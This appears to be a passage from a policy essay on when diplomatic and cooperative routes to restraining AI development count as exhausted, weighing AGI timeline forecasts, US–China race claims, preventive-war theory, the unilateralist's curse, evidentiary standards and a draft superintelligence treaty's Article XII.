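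In January 2025 Kokotajlo's estimated date was 2027. It moved to 2028 by April, to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026. Over the year, Kokotajlo's estimate of the time left roughly doubled, from two and a half years to almost five, instead of falling by one year. Neither had ever claimed to be confident of a particular year. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI, describes a similar shift across the field, where expected timelines shortened in early 2025 and then lengthened past where they had started.

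The forecasts then began to move earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses".

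The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything, the milestone they had earlier called AGI. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 per cent chance.

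Outsiders can't easily check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

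Other forecasters expect a much later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The survey came before METR's assessment and used its own definition of AGI, which includes a limit on cost. Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. A model had already reached 3.1 hours when the survey closed.

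To put these dates into the model, we assume, very crudely, that the window closes when AGI arrives and that the chance of its arrival is the same in every six-month period. We keep the invented numbers from before for everything else, so acting now is always worth 0.40.

| Forecast | Chance the window closes in six months | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | about 1% | 0.42 |
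| Kokotajlo, January 2026, from the AI Futures Project | about 7% | 0.41 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, taking even odds before 2028 | about 26% | 0.38 |

The first two forecasts favour waiting and the third favours acting. An actor who gave equal weight to the surveyed experts and the November forecast would put the chance of closure at about 14 per cent, almost exactly the break-even point, and so could not decide from the forecasts alone. Even on the November forecast alone, waiting would be better if e were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and few people could estimate the chances of their own plan that precisely.

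The assumption that the window closes when AGI arrives could also be wrong, since it might close earlier or later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a group of people might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. More powerful AI developed later could not undo this, because the same people would control it. A treaty may also have an earlier deadline. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters of AI chips as algorithms improve. To get the same assurance, they would have to track clusters a third as large each year, or one twenty-seventh the size after three years.

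However, people can postpone AGI. The November forecast explicitly applies only if nobody slows down on purpose. If the leading companies paused for a year, there would probably be more time to act, even if the pause solved nothing else. An actor who treats the forecast as a fixed deadline has therefore already assumed that this kind of cooperation will fail.

### Acting without a date

Claiming that time has run out means claiming that no cooperative route could still succeed before the window for action closes. Someone who thinks the window might close next year or in twenty years can't know that from the deadline alone. They can still say that the risk of the window closing has become too high to keep waiting. This weaker claim can be reasonable, but it requires a forecast of when the window will close and estimates of how likely the talks and the action are to succeed. It should also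 change when the forecast does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes "We are running out of time" and soon adds that the estimates could be wrong or the laboratories could choose to stop. These statements are consistent, because time can be running out while some remains.

The obvious reply is that anyone who waits for certainty will act too late. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist whom Schmitt quotes, asked: "Are we to delay averting our destruction until it has become inevitable?" The reply is especially strong for AI. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, as the draft superintelligence treaty notes, so the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Recent forecasting errors also support the reply. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated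 it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less than occurred. Small risks also add up. If a window for action has a 95 per cent chance of staying open through each half-year, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of staying open for five years.

This defeats the demand for certainty, but an actor may still owe an estimate. Schmitt holds that states may tolerate more uncertainty when the possible harm is catastrophic. That seems right for uncertainty about the threat, but the size of a catastrophe doesn't by itself shorten the time we should wait, because cooperation would avert the same catastrophe. If the danger is so great that the harm done by the action hardly counts, we can set c to zero. With w at 0.95, waiting is still slightly better, at 0.51 against 0.50. A faster-closing window,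 a worse chance of cooperation or a better plan would justify acting sooner.

Past errors do not all favour acting quickly, either. Kokotajlo's January 2025 forecast now looks better than his January 2026 one, so people may have been wrong to relax when the forecast date moved later. But even if 2027 turns out to be correct, anyone who took decisive action in January 2025 would have given up at least two years in which governments and companies might have changed their minds.

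Uncertainty about the deadline is a much better argument for cooperating early than for using force early. The draft treaty relies on it to argue for conservative limits now instead of a pause later, and Lifland and colleagues responded to their shortest forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause may delay some benefits, but governments and companies can lift it if the forecast proves wrong, whereas they can't undo an attack.

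## Incentives to declare diplomacy hopeless, and to prolong it

Whether to wait for a stalled negotiation depends partly on how likely it is to succeed, and the people who estimate this often have something to gain from a particular answer. Four pressures can lead them to declare failure too early. Declaring failure may suit their interests, they may fear a rival that is growing stronger, they may already be committed to a drastic plan, and their own predictions of failure may make an agreement less likely. But developers, diplomats and campaigners can also have reasons to keep hopeless talks going.

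### The race with China

Anyone who wants to race or attack benefits if others think restraint is impossible. When a legislator asks an AI company to slow down, the company can reply that its Chinese rivals won't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how often American technology companies have made this argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI." Just after President Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI had received a $249 million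 Defense Department deal in 2022. The AI Now Institute complains that industry interests also use the race to argue against antitrust law.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, calls the story of a race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His co-author, writing in Transformer, points out that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has not centralised the country's computing power, as a serious state-led attempt would require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that researchers still move between countries and developers publish many leading models openly, which would be unlikely in a real race between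 governments. According to a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race that does exist is mainly between American companies.

This is good evidence that China had no crash programme, but much weaker evidence that it would accept limits. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and a government could change its plans or hide them. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the race between the two superpowers as real and barely controlled, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

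But the existence of a race doesn't make it inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race when they signed the test-ban treaty in 1963. People who say that China will never agree to limits need evidence about how it responds to serious offers, and the size of its AI industry isn't such evidence. Brewer writes in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest* that American political culture has at times treated negotiating as weakness, so dismissing talks may also be politically safer than proposing them.

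Companies mostly use the claim that AI development is inevitable to justify building faster. Someone who wants to stop AI projects by force could use the same claim to argue that treaties are hopeless, but they would then be relying on publicity from the companies they oppose.

### Fear of a rival's future power

A government may also give up on talks because it expects its rival to become too strong to be held to an agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war is costly, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight because a state that is growing stronger can't commit to honouring the settlement later.

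Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 10 units this year and a tenth less each year after that, or 100 units in total. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 20 per cent chance from next year, and it would lose 10 units by fighting, even if it won. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B. A permanent split of 55 for B and 45 for A would be better than war for both. But A could demand far more next year, when B would accept anything better than a war worth only about 9 to it in today's terms. Even if A gave B all 10 of this year's units, B would end up with only about 19, so it fights now.

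Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. German leaders had this fear about Russia before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks that nobody could have enforced such a promise and that it was not worth proposing. This is a respectable argument that an untried route was futile, but a government that simply wanted a war could have made it too. Fearon also doubts that fear of Russia's future power caused the war by itself.

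*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence. The first country to build it might become so powerful that no other country could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Rivals might then prefer war to any promise it could make. However, if nobody could control superintelligence, the country that built it would not gain this power. Its rivals would then have less reason to fear domination than to fear the technology itself, which would also endanger the country that built it.

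Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving up some of its new strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* looks for similar steps the United States could take. "Restraint" here means not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than not building it. A public promise would put America's reputation at stake, but the gains from domination might be worth more than any reputation. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. A sincere government might also be replaced by an aggressive one. Steps that would make domination difficult or impossible would be more convincing, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

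The reassurance doesn't have to be complete, because rivals can't be sure that AI will bring such power, that America will get it first, or that America would abuse it. In the example, suppose B keeps its 55 unless A both gains the extra power and exploits it, in which case B ends up with 14.5. B should then wait as long as it thinks the chance of this is below about 12 per cent. If B would lose 40 in a war instead of 10, as it easily might in a nuclear war, it should wait unless the chance is above about 70 per cent. So even modest reassurance could avert a preventive war between nuclear powers.

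### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and two co-authors, including Wang, who bought the newspaper advertisement, think that fear of sabotage could deter rival powers from bidding for AI dominance. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that make AI dangerous, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But they also argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, and they have not given up on agreement. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and expect states to have good reasons to adopt verification during the standoff.

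They treat physical attack as a last resort only in the sense that states should try milder kinds of sabotage first, which is much less demanding than requiring every cooperative route to be exhausted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even this order would last. As AI projects become more important, their owners will probably protect them better, and the milder methods may stop working. States would then have only the most dangerous threat left, and might carry it out because they were wrong about what a rival was building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, since they think an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war.

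In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) also rate the risk of war as high in a world where governments threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to observe the work and interfere. Security seems unlikely to stay in that narrow range for long.

Such a regime could lead governments to give up on talks early. A government that expects a rival's project to become invulnerable next year has only until then to act, and may decide not to risk another round of negotiations. Developers who fear sabotage also have a reason to hide their work, which would make a treaty harder to verify. On the other hand, a standoff that frightened both sides might be the painful stalemate that, in Zartman's theory, makes governments ready to negotiate. Nobody has tried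 such a regime for AI, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

### Commitment to a drastic plan

People who have committed themselves to a drastic plan usually want it to be necessary. They can convince themselves that it is, without lying, through motivated reasoning, which means testing unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. For example, they may take a government's refusal to negotiate at face value but question its sincerity when it agrees. Questioning sincerity is sensible, but doing so only when the news is good biases them toward concluding that talks are failing.

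The pressure to declare diplomacy hopeless grows with what people have given up. A campaigner who has left a job and risked prison for a plan would find it painful to learn that a few more meetings with legislators might have worked. A military staff that has spent years preparing an attack has a similar problem. Groups can increase this pressure, because members who begin to doubt the plan tend to leave. This is one way a team could end up with the distrustful membership Critch warned about.

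A small bias can change the decision. In the earlier model of waiting, with the same invented numbers and a one-in-five chance that the window closes, an actor should wait if cooperation has more than about a 7 per cent chance of success. An actor who thinks the chance is 5 per cent when it is really 10 will act too soon. Overrating the plan has the same effect, and people are especially likely to overrate a plan they devised.

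Motivated reasoning is easier to allege than to prove, but the order of events gives some evidence. If people had settled on force before anyone tried to negotiate, their later verdict that negotiation failed deserves suspicion. But prudent people also make contingency plans, so having a plan ready doesn't show that they wanted to use it.

### When predicting failure causes it

Saying that the other side will never agree can make agreement less likely. Suppose two governments each choose whether to restrain their AI projects or race. The table gives the payoffs to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

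| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each government does best if both show restraint (worth 4) and worst if it alone does (worth 0). Racing is worth 3 if the other side shows restraint and 2 if it races too. If q is the chance that the other side will show restraint, the expected value of restraint is 4q and that of racing is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore better only if q is more than two-thirds.

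Suppose a government thinks the chance that the other side will show restraint is 0.7. Restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it chooses restraint. Then a respected adviser says that the other side can't be trusted, and the government lowers its estimate to 0.6. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. Once the other side sees this, its best reply is to race too, and both get 2 instead of 4. The adviser can then cite the rival's programme as proof that the warning was right.

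This happens only near the threshold. Lowering the estimate from 0.95 to 0.85, or from 0.5 to 0.4, wouldn't change the decision. An adviser does harm by being more pessimistic than the evidence justifies, but shouldn't hide bad news either. If the real chance were 0.3, racing would be worth 2.3 and restraint only 1.2, so false optimism would also do harm.

Fearon doubts that this kind of game, called a stag hunt, could cause much trouble between states, because two governments whose only problem was coordination could simply talk to each other. But with these payoffs, talk alone isn't very convincing. Even a government that intends to race wants the other side to show restraint, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. So a government would promise restraint whether or not it meant it. Inspections would help more than promises because they would show what each side was doing.

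The result also depends on the payoff from racing alone. That payoff is only 3 here because the winner might lose control of what it built. If it were 3.5, each government would have to be 80 per cent sure that the other would restrain itself before doing the same. If it were more than 4, racing would be better whatever the other side did, so trust would not help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this last view to advocates of racing, and reply that it exaggerates the value of winning and understates the danger.

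In one of their revised tables, racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, while a mutual race is worth 1 and restraining alone is worth 0. These payoffs favour racing if a government has any doubt that its rival will restrain. But they argue that a government's choice affects what its rival does. If, for example, the rival would restrain with probability 0.6 after seeing restraint but only 0.1 after seeing racing, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.2. Whether restraint makes sense may therefore depend on whether rivals can see each other's choices in time to respond.

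### Reasons to keep talking

Talks can also go on too long. A developer or government that is ahead in AI may gain from a negotiation that never ends, because it can keep building in the meantime and ask its critics not to disturb the talks. It only has to offer enough to keep the others negotiating, such as a new working group or a promise to study inspections. If it has no intention of agreeing, this is a sham negotiation. No single meeting looks like the right moment to walk out, so the other side may keep waiting until its chance to act has passed.

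People who study diplomacy use the term "side effects", familiar from Fred Iklé's *How Nations Negotiate*, for what a government gains from talks whether or not they lead to an agreement. Some side effects help everyone, as when regular meetings give officials someone to call in a crisis. Others help only one side. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* notes that talks can show the public that a government has "gone the extra mile" before it turns to other action.

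A sham negotiation can also prepare the way for force. Fearon cites a historian's account that on the evening of 27 July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, only wanted to convince Britain that Berlin was trying to prevent a war, so that Russia would get the blame and Britain would stay neutral. Any last-resort claim that relies on a record of talks is therefore open to the doubt that one party may never have meant them to succeed.

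It can be hard to tell sham negotiations from hard bargaining. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Russia refused to make any real concessions. Russian leaders didn't want a war in Asia, but they thought Japan was too weak to start one. The Japanese had good reasons to be more confident, but they couldn't explain them without giving away their military plans, and the Russians might not have believed them anyway. Japan decided on war in February 1904. Russia's refusal had looked final, but it rested at least partly on a mistake about Japan's strength.

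Advocates of cooperation also have reasons not to admit failure. Diplomats who have spent ten years on a treaty don't want to hear that their work was wasted, and a campaign group that declares its cause hopeless will struggle to raise money. Like the people who want drastic action, they can interpret almost anything as support for their view, treating each meeting as progress and each refusal as a temporary setback. In 2015, fourteen years after the Doha round of trade talks began, some governments still wanted to reaffirm its mandate. Such delay was tolerable in trade talks but wouldn't be when the time to act is running out.

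A company that wants to keep building AI could benefit if governments give up on diplomacy too early or pursue it for too long. It could tell legislators that an agreement with China is impossible, and tell protesters that governments are already discussing one. These statements are hard to reconcile, but either might help the company avoid a binding limit.

### What a motive proves

If someone has a motive for reaching a verdict, that is a reason to check the verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. A roofer who says that a roof needs replacing will profit from the work, but may still be right.

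A person's motives affect how much we learn from their saying that a negotiation is hopeless. Suppose we think there is an even chance that it is. A contractor who profits from the race would call it hopeless 90 per cent of the time if it were, and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, so hearing the contractor say so should raise our estimate only to about 53 per cent. A negotiator who has worked for years on the treaty would admit that it was hopeless half the time if it were, and only 5 per cent of the time if it weren't, so the same statement from the negotiator should raise our estimate to about 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why an admission against someone's interest is much stronger evidence. The contractor's statement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make success more likely.

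Arguments and documents don't lose their force when the person presenting them has something to gain, because other people can examine them. Hendrycks and colleagues say a treaty without verification would be toothless, and engineers can test whether verification would work regardless of anyone's motives. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. Altman's interest in the money was a good reason to look for evidence of the Chinese project, but if officials had found any, his motive would no longer have mattered.

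## Who may declare the routes exhausted, and on what proof

Someone has to judge whether the cooperative routes are exhausted, and even people with nothing to gain may get this wrong because the judgment is hard. The harm from a mistake depends on how many actors can act on their own verdict and what they have to prove first. It also depends on whose options they consider, because a protester, a laboratory and a government can do very different things about AI.

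### Whose options count

Different actors can use different routes. A laboratory can stop its own work, and a government can make offers to other governments, but a protester cannot sign a treaty. We could say that a route is closed to any actor who can't use it, or only if nobody can use it.

The first view, that routes are exhausted once an actor's own options run out, is too permissive because it lets the people with the fewest options act first. A teenager who can't vote, or a group so unpopular that no legislator will meet it, would run out of options almost at once, even if governments were close to signing a treaty. Similarly, the tenant with the leaking ceiling had no key to the flat upstairs but still had to wait for the caretaker who did.

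Taken literally, the second view is too strict. The developers of a dangerous system can always stop, so no route would count as exhausted until the catastrophe had happened. We accept that police may rescue a hostage even though the kidnapper could still release her.

A better test is what the people who can use a route are likely to do in the time left, including after the actor has tried to persuade them. The caretaker's key matters because he is on his way. The kidnapper's power to release the hostage matters little because he probably won't use it. A protester therefore has to consider treaty talks, but may discount a laboratory's power to stop if there is good evidence that it won't stop.

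An actor does not need to predict what it will do with its own options, because it decides that itself. Suppose five laboratories would each pause if the other four did, but none has said so. Each can truthfully report that no rival has offered to pause, and may conclude that coordination has failed. All five would be wrong, since one public offer might be enough to bring about a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes developers who fear a catastrophe as stuck in this sort of collective action problem. It notes that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him.

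An actor that has never offered restraint can fairly say that stopping alone would achieve little. The same paper estimates that if the United States paused by itself, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But the actor could have tested its rivals, with little sacrifice, by offering to stop if they did. It may not cite a failure of coordination that its own silence helps to cause and that it could still put right, though it may cite the rivals' refusal if someone else made them the same offer. California's necessity defence similarly excludes people who substantially contributed to the emergency. A laboratory that raced for years and then sabotaged its rivals because nobody would slow down would face this objection, but a bystander citing the same failure would not.

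### The unilateralist's curse

When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth releases them because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms.

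Suppose that ten actors could each take decisive action and that the cooperative routes are still open. If each actor has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the routes are exhausted, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even if none of them is selfish or reckless.

In the general model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

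1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the action is harmful by one standard deviation. A single actor would then go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four actors the chance that somebody does is about half.

Requiring several actors to agree makes a wrong verdict much less likely. If five actors each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of a wrong verdict is 41 per cent when any one of them can act alone, but about 0.9 per cent when at least three must agree.

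The group may also miss a case in which the routes are exhausted. If each member would recognise such a case 70 per cent of the time, three or more of the five would do so 84 per cent of the time. All five would do so only 17 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimity would usually block a correct verdict. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the member with the gloomiest view of a proposal can block it for everyone.

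An actor with nobody to vote with can still correct for the curse by asking why others in the same position haven't acted. If it starts with even odds that the routes are exhausted, and has the error rates just given, its own finding of exhaustion should raise the probability to about 88 per cent. If it then learns that nine equally reliable actors independently reached the opposite verdict, the probability falls to about 1 in 2,800. It has to ask them, because their inaction doesn't show which verdict they reached. Some may agree that the routes are exhausted but think the action disproportionate or fear prison.

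All these figures assume that people err independently. Suppose half of each actor's 10 per cent risk comes from a source they all trust, such as a single forecast, which misleads all of them or none. The chance that at least three of the five are wrong then rises from 0.9 to about 5 per cent, and adding more members who trust the same source would barely reduce it. Among the ten who can act alone, the chance that somebody wrongly acts falls from 65 to about 45 per cent, because their mistakes tend to coincide. A comment on the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same point about a population that takes its opinions from one guru: the agreement among its members proves very little. Five people who all expect AGI next year because they read the same scenario should count as little more than one.

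The essay itself raises the objection that a rule of conformity would have held back people who were right. Its examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, though they suspect we remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. This is a good objection to conformity in general, but it is weaker here. Ellsberg gave people information so they could judge for themselves, and Tubman didn't need a disputed forecast to know that slavery was wrong. Someone who attacks an AI project relies on such a forecast, and nobody can reverse the attack if the forecast is wrong.

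Not everyone needs to be cautious about everything. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that a researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because later trials will catch the mistake. International negotiations provide a similar check by making governments compare their estimates. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. The curse also applies to developers, since the laboratory most confident that its system is safe is the most likely to build it.

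Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among those able to act, but note that people who thought the action wrong may never have acquired the means to take it. A panel made up only of groups that had prepared for decisive action would therefore be biased toward acting. There is also a case for giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, and denying one to any actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

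### What an actor should have to show

A majority vote protects against random mistakes, but it doesn't show outsiders why the majority agreed. Governments that go to war also usually leave outsiders without evidence that they exhausted the other measures, according to Leaning (2016) in *The Path to Last Resort*, an essay in Daedalus. Just war theory leaves the decision to a legitimate authority, but Leaning finds little discussion of who assembles the evidence or how.

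Leaning wants citizens to be able to ask for the record and see what warnings a government received, how it responded, and whether the responses matched the warnings. The government must also explain why any measures it didn't try seemed impossible or useless. Leaning argues that the standard has risen, because governments now have more measures short of war and more people are watching.

A similar record for AI would list each proposal, its terms, who received it, when, and what they replied. A long record can still mislead, since twenty letters to officials with no power over AI may look like a thorough effort. For each entry, reviewers should therefore return to the earlier questions of whether the offer was genuine and who took part.

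Actors should also say in advance what would count as failure. For example, a campaign could announce in January that it will consider a bill dead if a committee rejects it and no legislator will reintroduce it in time. If a new sponsor appears in June, everyone can see that the bill is still alive. Without the announcement, the campaign could decide in June that the bill had always been too weak. The same goes for war. According to *Ethics Foundations*, a text on military ethics, it would be very hard to show that war was a last resort without first stating publicly what the other side had done wrong.

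An opponent can exploit published criteria by doing just enough to keep them from being met. If the criterion is that talks have stopped, the opponent can agree to one more meeting. Criteria based on results, such as whether talks have produced a draft text with workable inspections, are harder to exploit. An actor may need to revise its criteria when forecasts change, but it should do so publicly and before the events the criteria concern.

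Lango rightly places the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, and demands clear and convincing evidence for small military operations as well as invasions, and from insurgents as well as governments. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, the burden effectively fell on the other side. UN inspectors did not corroborate the Bush administration's claims, but they didn't have enough "evidence of absence" to stop the war (Axworthy and Dorn, 2016, *New Technology for Peace & Protection*).

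How confident an actor should be depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost C units and the action itself does c units of harm. If the routes are exhausted, acting reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 60 per cent. If a route is still open, leaving it alone would reduce the chance to 30 per cent, but acting destroys the route and leaves the chance at 60. Acting therefore gains 0.2C − c if the routes are exhausted and loses 0.3C + c if they aren't. Leaving aside the option of waiting, acting is worthwhile only if the probability that the routes are exhausted is above

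(0.3C + c) ÷ 0.5C = 0.6 + 2c/C

If C is 100, the actor must be 62 per cent sure before doing 1 unit of harm, 70 per cent sure before doing 5, and 84 per cent sure before doing 12. Doing more than 20 units would never be worthwhile. A larger catastrophe lowers the required confidence, but never below 60 per cent, because the open route would have helped avert the same catastrophe. A sit-in that left the talks undisturbed would need much less confidence, because little would be lost if it proved unnecessary.

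### Article XII of the draft treaty

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how hard it is to turn these safeguards into rules. Under Article XII, a member state may take "Protective Actions", up to military action, on credible evidence that someone is developing or is about to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Protective Actions should be a last resort. Other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, come first except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.

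The article requires other measures to precede force, but it sets no minimum duration for them and no test for whether they have failed. A state could ban visas one day, attack the next, and claim to have followed the list, even though force would not really be a last resort. The state also doesn't have to explain in its public statement what it tried and why nothing else would work, which is the kind of record Leaning found missing. Requiring that explanation would add one line to the draft.

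The standard of proof is also fairly low. "Credible evidence" is a weaker standard than Lango's clear and convincing evidence, and it applies to the danger, not the lack of alternatives. The draft agreement also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This makes the limits easier to enforce, but they are low. The agreement would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, used about four times as many.

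The acting state decides for itself whether there is an emergency. Article XII also says that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action, so a state could call almost any violation time-sensitive. A separate dispute procedure gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The drafters hope this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

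According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against its own attack. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, instead has a council of fifteen that decides by majority. Its authors say they are not well versed in international law and offer it only as an illustration. The larger council would be a fairer judge, since no member could veto a finding, but the two leading AI powers might be less willing to accept it. In either version, the council reviews the action only afterwards, so it can punish a mistake but not prevent one.

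States outside the treaty have less protection. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It*, like the one in MIRI's later draft, applies to them too, although a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. Members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression, but a non-member has promised nothing and might retaliate. The dispute procedure covers complaints between members, so it doesn't guarantee a non-member five days to explain itself. A state that withdraws can also still face Protective Actions, but it once accepted that rule. To justify action against a state that never joined, members would have to rely on self-defence, and probably on the disputed claim that a state may strike before an attack is imminent.

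Before using force against a non-member, the coalition should at least have offered it reasonable terms for joining. The draft suggests security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. A state that refused might object only to the terms, such as having no seat on the council, and might accept a better offer.

When a member breaks an agreement it has signed, the others only have to show that they can't make that state comply, because cooperation in general has largely succeeded and the offender accepted the rules in advance. When no agreement exists, an actor has to show that one is out of reach, and it has no agreed list of prior measures and no council to answer to. An actor today therefore can't claim the permission in Article XII by following the article's steps. MIRI also doesn't treat the present lack of political will as final, observing in its summary that governments often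 lack the will for a policy until they suddenly find it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

### Captured or slow reviewers

A body that certifies exhaustion could make matters worse. If AI companies captured it, it might conclude every year that the talks should continue. If a government that wanted to attack gained influence over it, it might certify exhaustion too soon. Even an honest body could take so long to decide that it would be too late to act.

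One protection against capture is to have different institutions appoint the members, so that a company would have to win over three of five. Another is to provide an alternative when one body is blocked. Axworthy and Dorn describe an international commission's 2001 proposal that other states should protect people from mass atrocities if their own government would not. The commission wanted the Security Council to authorise any use of force, and asked the permanent members not to veto action that a majority supported. If the Council failed to act, the General Assembly or a regional organisation might authorise force instead. But if an actor can choose among reviewers, the unilateralist's curse returns. If three bodies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving the action, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent.

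Delay is easier to reduce. If the actor has published its criteria and kept its record up to date, the reviewers can do most of their work in advance and need to check only the latest events. Another article of the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change certain limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A similar rule could let a state take reversible steps, such as suspending chip exports, while the council considers anything more serious. An attack can't be undone, so it needs more review beforehand.

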